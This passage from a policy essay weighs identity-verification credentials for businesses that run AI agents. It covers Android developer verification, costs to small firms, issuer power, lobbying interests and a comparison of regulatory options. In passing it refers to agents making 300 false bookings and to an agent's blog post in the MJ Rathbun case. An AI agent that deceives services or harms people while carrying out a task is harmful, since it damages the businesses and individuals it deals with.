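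The figure supports the plan less than it seems to, because Google's store also scans and reviews apps, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to knowing who the developers are. Criminals who buy front companies to get code-signing certificates could do the same to get this credential. Still, requiring a fee and a document for each new identity makes it more expensive to return under another name after a ban.

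F-Droid, a volunteer-run store for free software, warned in September 2025 that the rule would end the project. F-Droid distributes apps by many independent developers, and it can neither make them register with Google nor register their apps as its own. Critics also objected that Google would control who may publish software outside its own store, and that some developers have good reasons to stay anonymous.

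Google then made two concessions. Students and hobbyists can get a free account that lets them share apps with up to 20 devices. Experienced users can install unverified apps after a series of warnings and a one-time 24-hour wait, which is meant to interrupt a scammer who is pressuring someone to hurry.

Both concessions could apply to agents. A hobbyist's agent might deal with a limited number of services without a full check, and an unidentified agent might wait a day before a large booking takes effect. But an Android user who trusts an unverified app can override the block on their own phone, while a hobbyist can't make a hotel accept their agent.

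### Who would bear the cost of a general requirement

A KYB check costs about the same for a large company as for a small one. At a hypothetical price of €300, the travel firm would spend less than one cent for each of its 40,000 customers, while a self-employed translator would spend the whole €300 on one user. Repeated checks, a staffed emergency contact and long-term log storage add costs that are also proportionally higher for small firms.

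Delay can cost more than fees. A start-up that had to wait the full 180 days in the AI AGENT Act draft could miss a summer season. A wrongly rejected firm loses more than a delayed one. The hypothetical check described earlier rejected 198 honest firms for every 80 dishonest ones it caught.

Small businesses also lose privacy. Envato's *Trader Status* tells sellers on its marketplace that EU law requires Envato to display a trader's name, address, email and telephone number. For someone who works from home, that means publishing a home address. A credential for agents could give the same information to every site the agent visits, unless the verifier kept the address on file and released only the name.

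Firms in countries with poor company registers face another obstacle. If a verifier can't confirm a company online, it has to pay someone to collect papers, and if it is also liable for mistakes, refusing the whole country may be cheaper. Banks have done this under anti-money-laundering rules, cutting off entire regions and lines of business. Such refusals would to some extent punish the wrong firms, since the shell-company experiments by Findley and colleagues found that anonymous companies were easier to get from sellers in rich countries than from sellers in developing ones. A verifier that accepted an American company from an online register and rejected a Kenyan one for lack of such a register would be favoring the firm that is easier to check, whether or not it is more honest.

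Small firms that can't get a credential, or don't want the work of getting one, can rent an agent from a large platform that has one. This makes sense for a dental practice, but if most small firms do it, a few platforms will hold the customer records, see the transactions and decide which businesses may use agents. Sine warns of a related outcome, in which each company's agents work best with its preferred shops and payment providers. The draft AI AGENT Act is meant to prevent this by requiring a platform that offers its own agent to give competing agents a functionally equivalent interface.

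Credential issuers would also gain power. Once most services demand a credential, an issuer could shut a company out of much of its trade within minutes by revoking it, and might do so because of a false complaint, a payment dispute or a government order. Companies would need notice, reasons, a quick appeal and a choice of several issuers, though dishonest firms would also benefit from that choice. The AI AGENT Act draft would bar certifiers that a single provider or platform owns, or that get most of their revenue from one. A certifier that got a third of its revenue from each of three large customers would still qualify.

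Many of the organizations calling for these checks, including GoDaddy, GLEIF and Vouched, would gain from them. So would Cloudflare, which sells services to the websites that would check signatures. The News/Media Alliance, a trade association of publishers, wrote the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, according to AdExchanger, and its members want control over who collects their articles. These interests are a reason to discount claims that verification is cheap and urgent, though they don't make the technical claims false. Some supporters of compulsory registration, including the academics behind the A-corp, have no related product to sell.

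### Mandate or narrower rule

| Option | Who would need a credential | Effect on the 300 false bookings | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General mandate | Every agent's operator | Names the travel firm | Heaviest on small firms and hobbyists; criminals buy front companies |
| Large payments and contact with people | Operators whose agents do either | None, if the rule looks only at each booking's price | Users can split payments |
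| Voluntary standards | Whoever wants one | Names the firm if it has joined | Slow, and weakest against deliberate harm |
| Liability rules | Nobody | Give the firm a reason to identify itself | Useless if no court can reach the responsible party |

Chan and colleagues favour the second option. They count telephone networks, messaging and crowdwork platforms, where people do small paid tasks, as ways of contacting people. Persuading someone to act can greatly extend what an agent can do. Banks already check identities for certain transactions, so a government could extend that system to agents.

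The costs would then fall mainly on operators with a good reason to be identifiable. The travel firm would need a credential before its agent phoned hotels, while a student whose agent compares fares would need nothing. The check would also make financial sense for a service that risks losing thousands on one transaction.

If credentials are compulsory only for payments over €10,000, a fraudster can make several payments of €9,000 instead. The rule therefore has to apply to an agent's total payments over time, and tracking that total requires an identifier that services share. A rule limited to payments would also not have applied to MJ Rathbun's blog post, and extending it to publishing would cover every anonymous writer who uses an agent.

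Voluntary standards cost the least and can change quickly, which is a strong argument for them while the internet's standards bodies are still debating the basics.

The AI AGENT Act draft would presume that a certified provider had met its duties to users unless someone showed otherwise. This would encourage certification but make it harder for customers to prove claims over agents that were certified but badly built. A credential that shows only who runs an agent is a particularly weak basis for this presumption, because it contains no information about the agent's quality.

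The European rule for distributors is better designed because it gives no one credit for holding a certificate and makes a distributor pay if it can't name a responsible company. A legislator could extend the principle to agents and to financial loss. An agent platform that couldn't identify the business behind an agent within a set time would be liable for the damage the agent caused, up to a limit. Platforms would then choose their own checks, with stricter ones for agents that can spend money than for those that only read web pages. They might also refuse small or foreign customers to avoid the risk, so the limit would have to be low enough that ordinary small customers were still worth serving.
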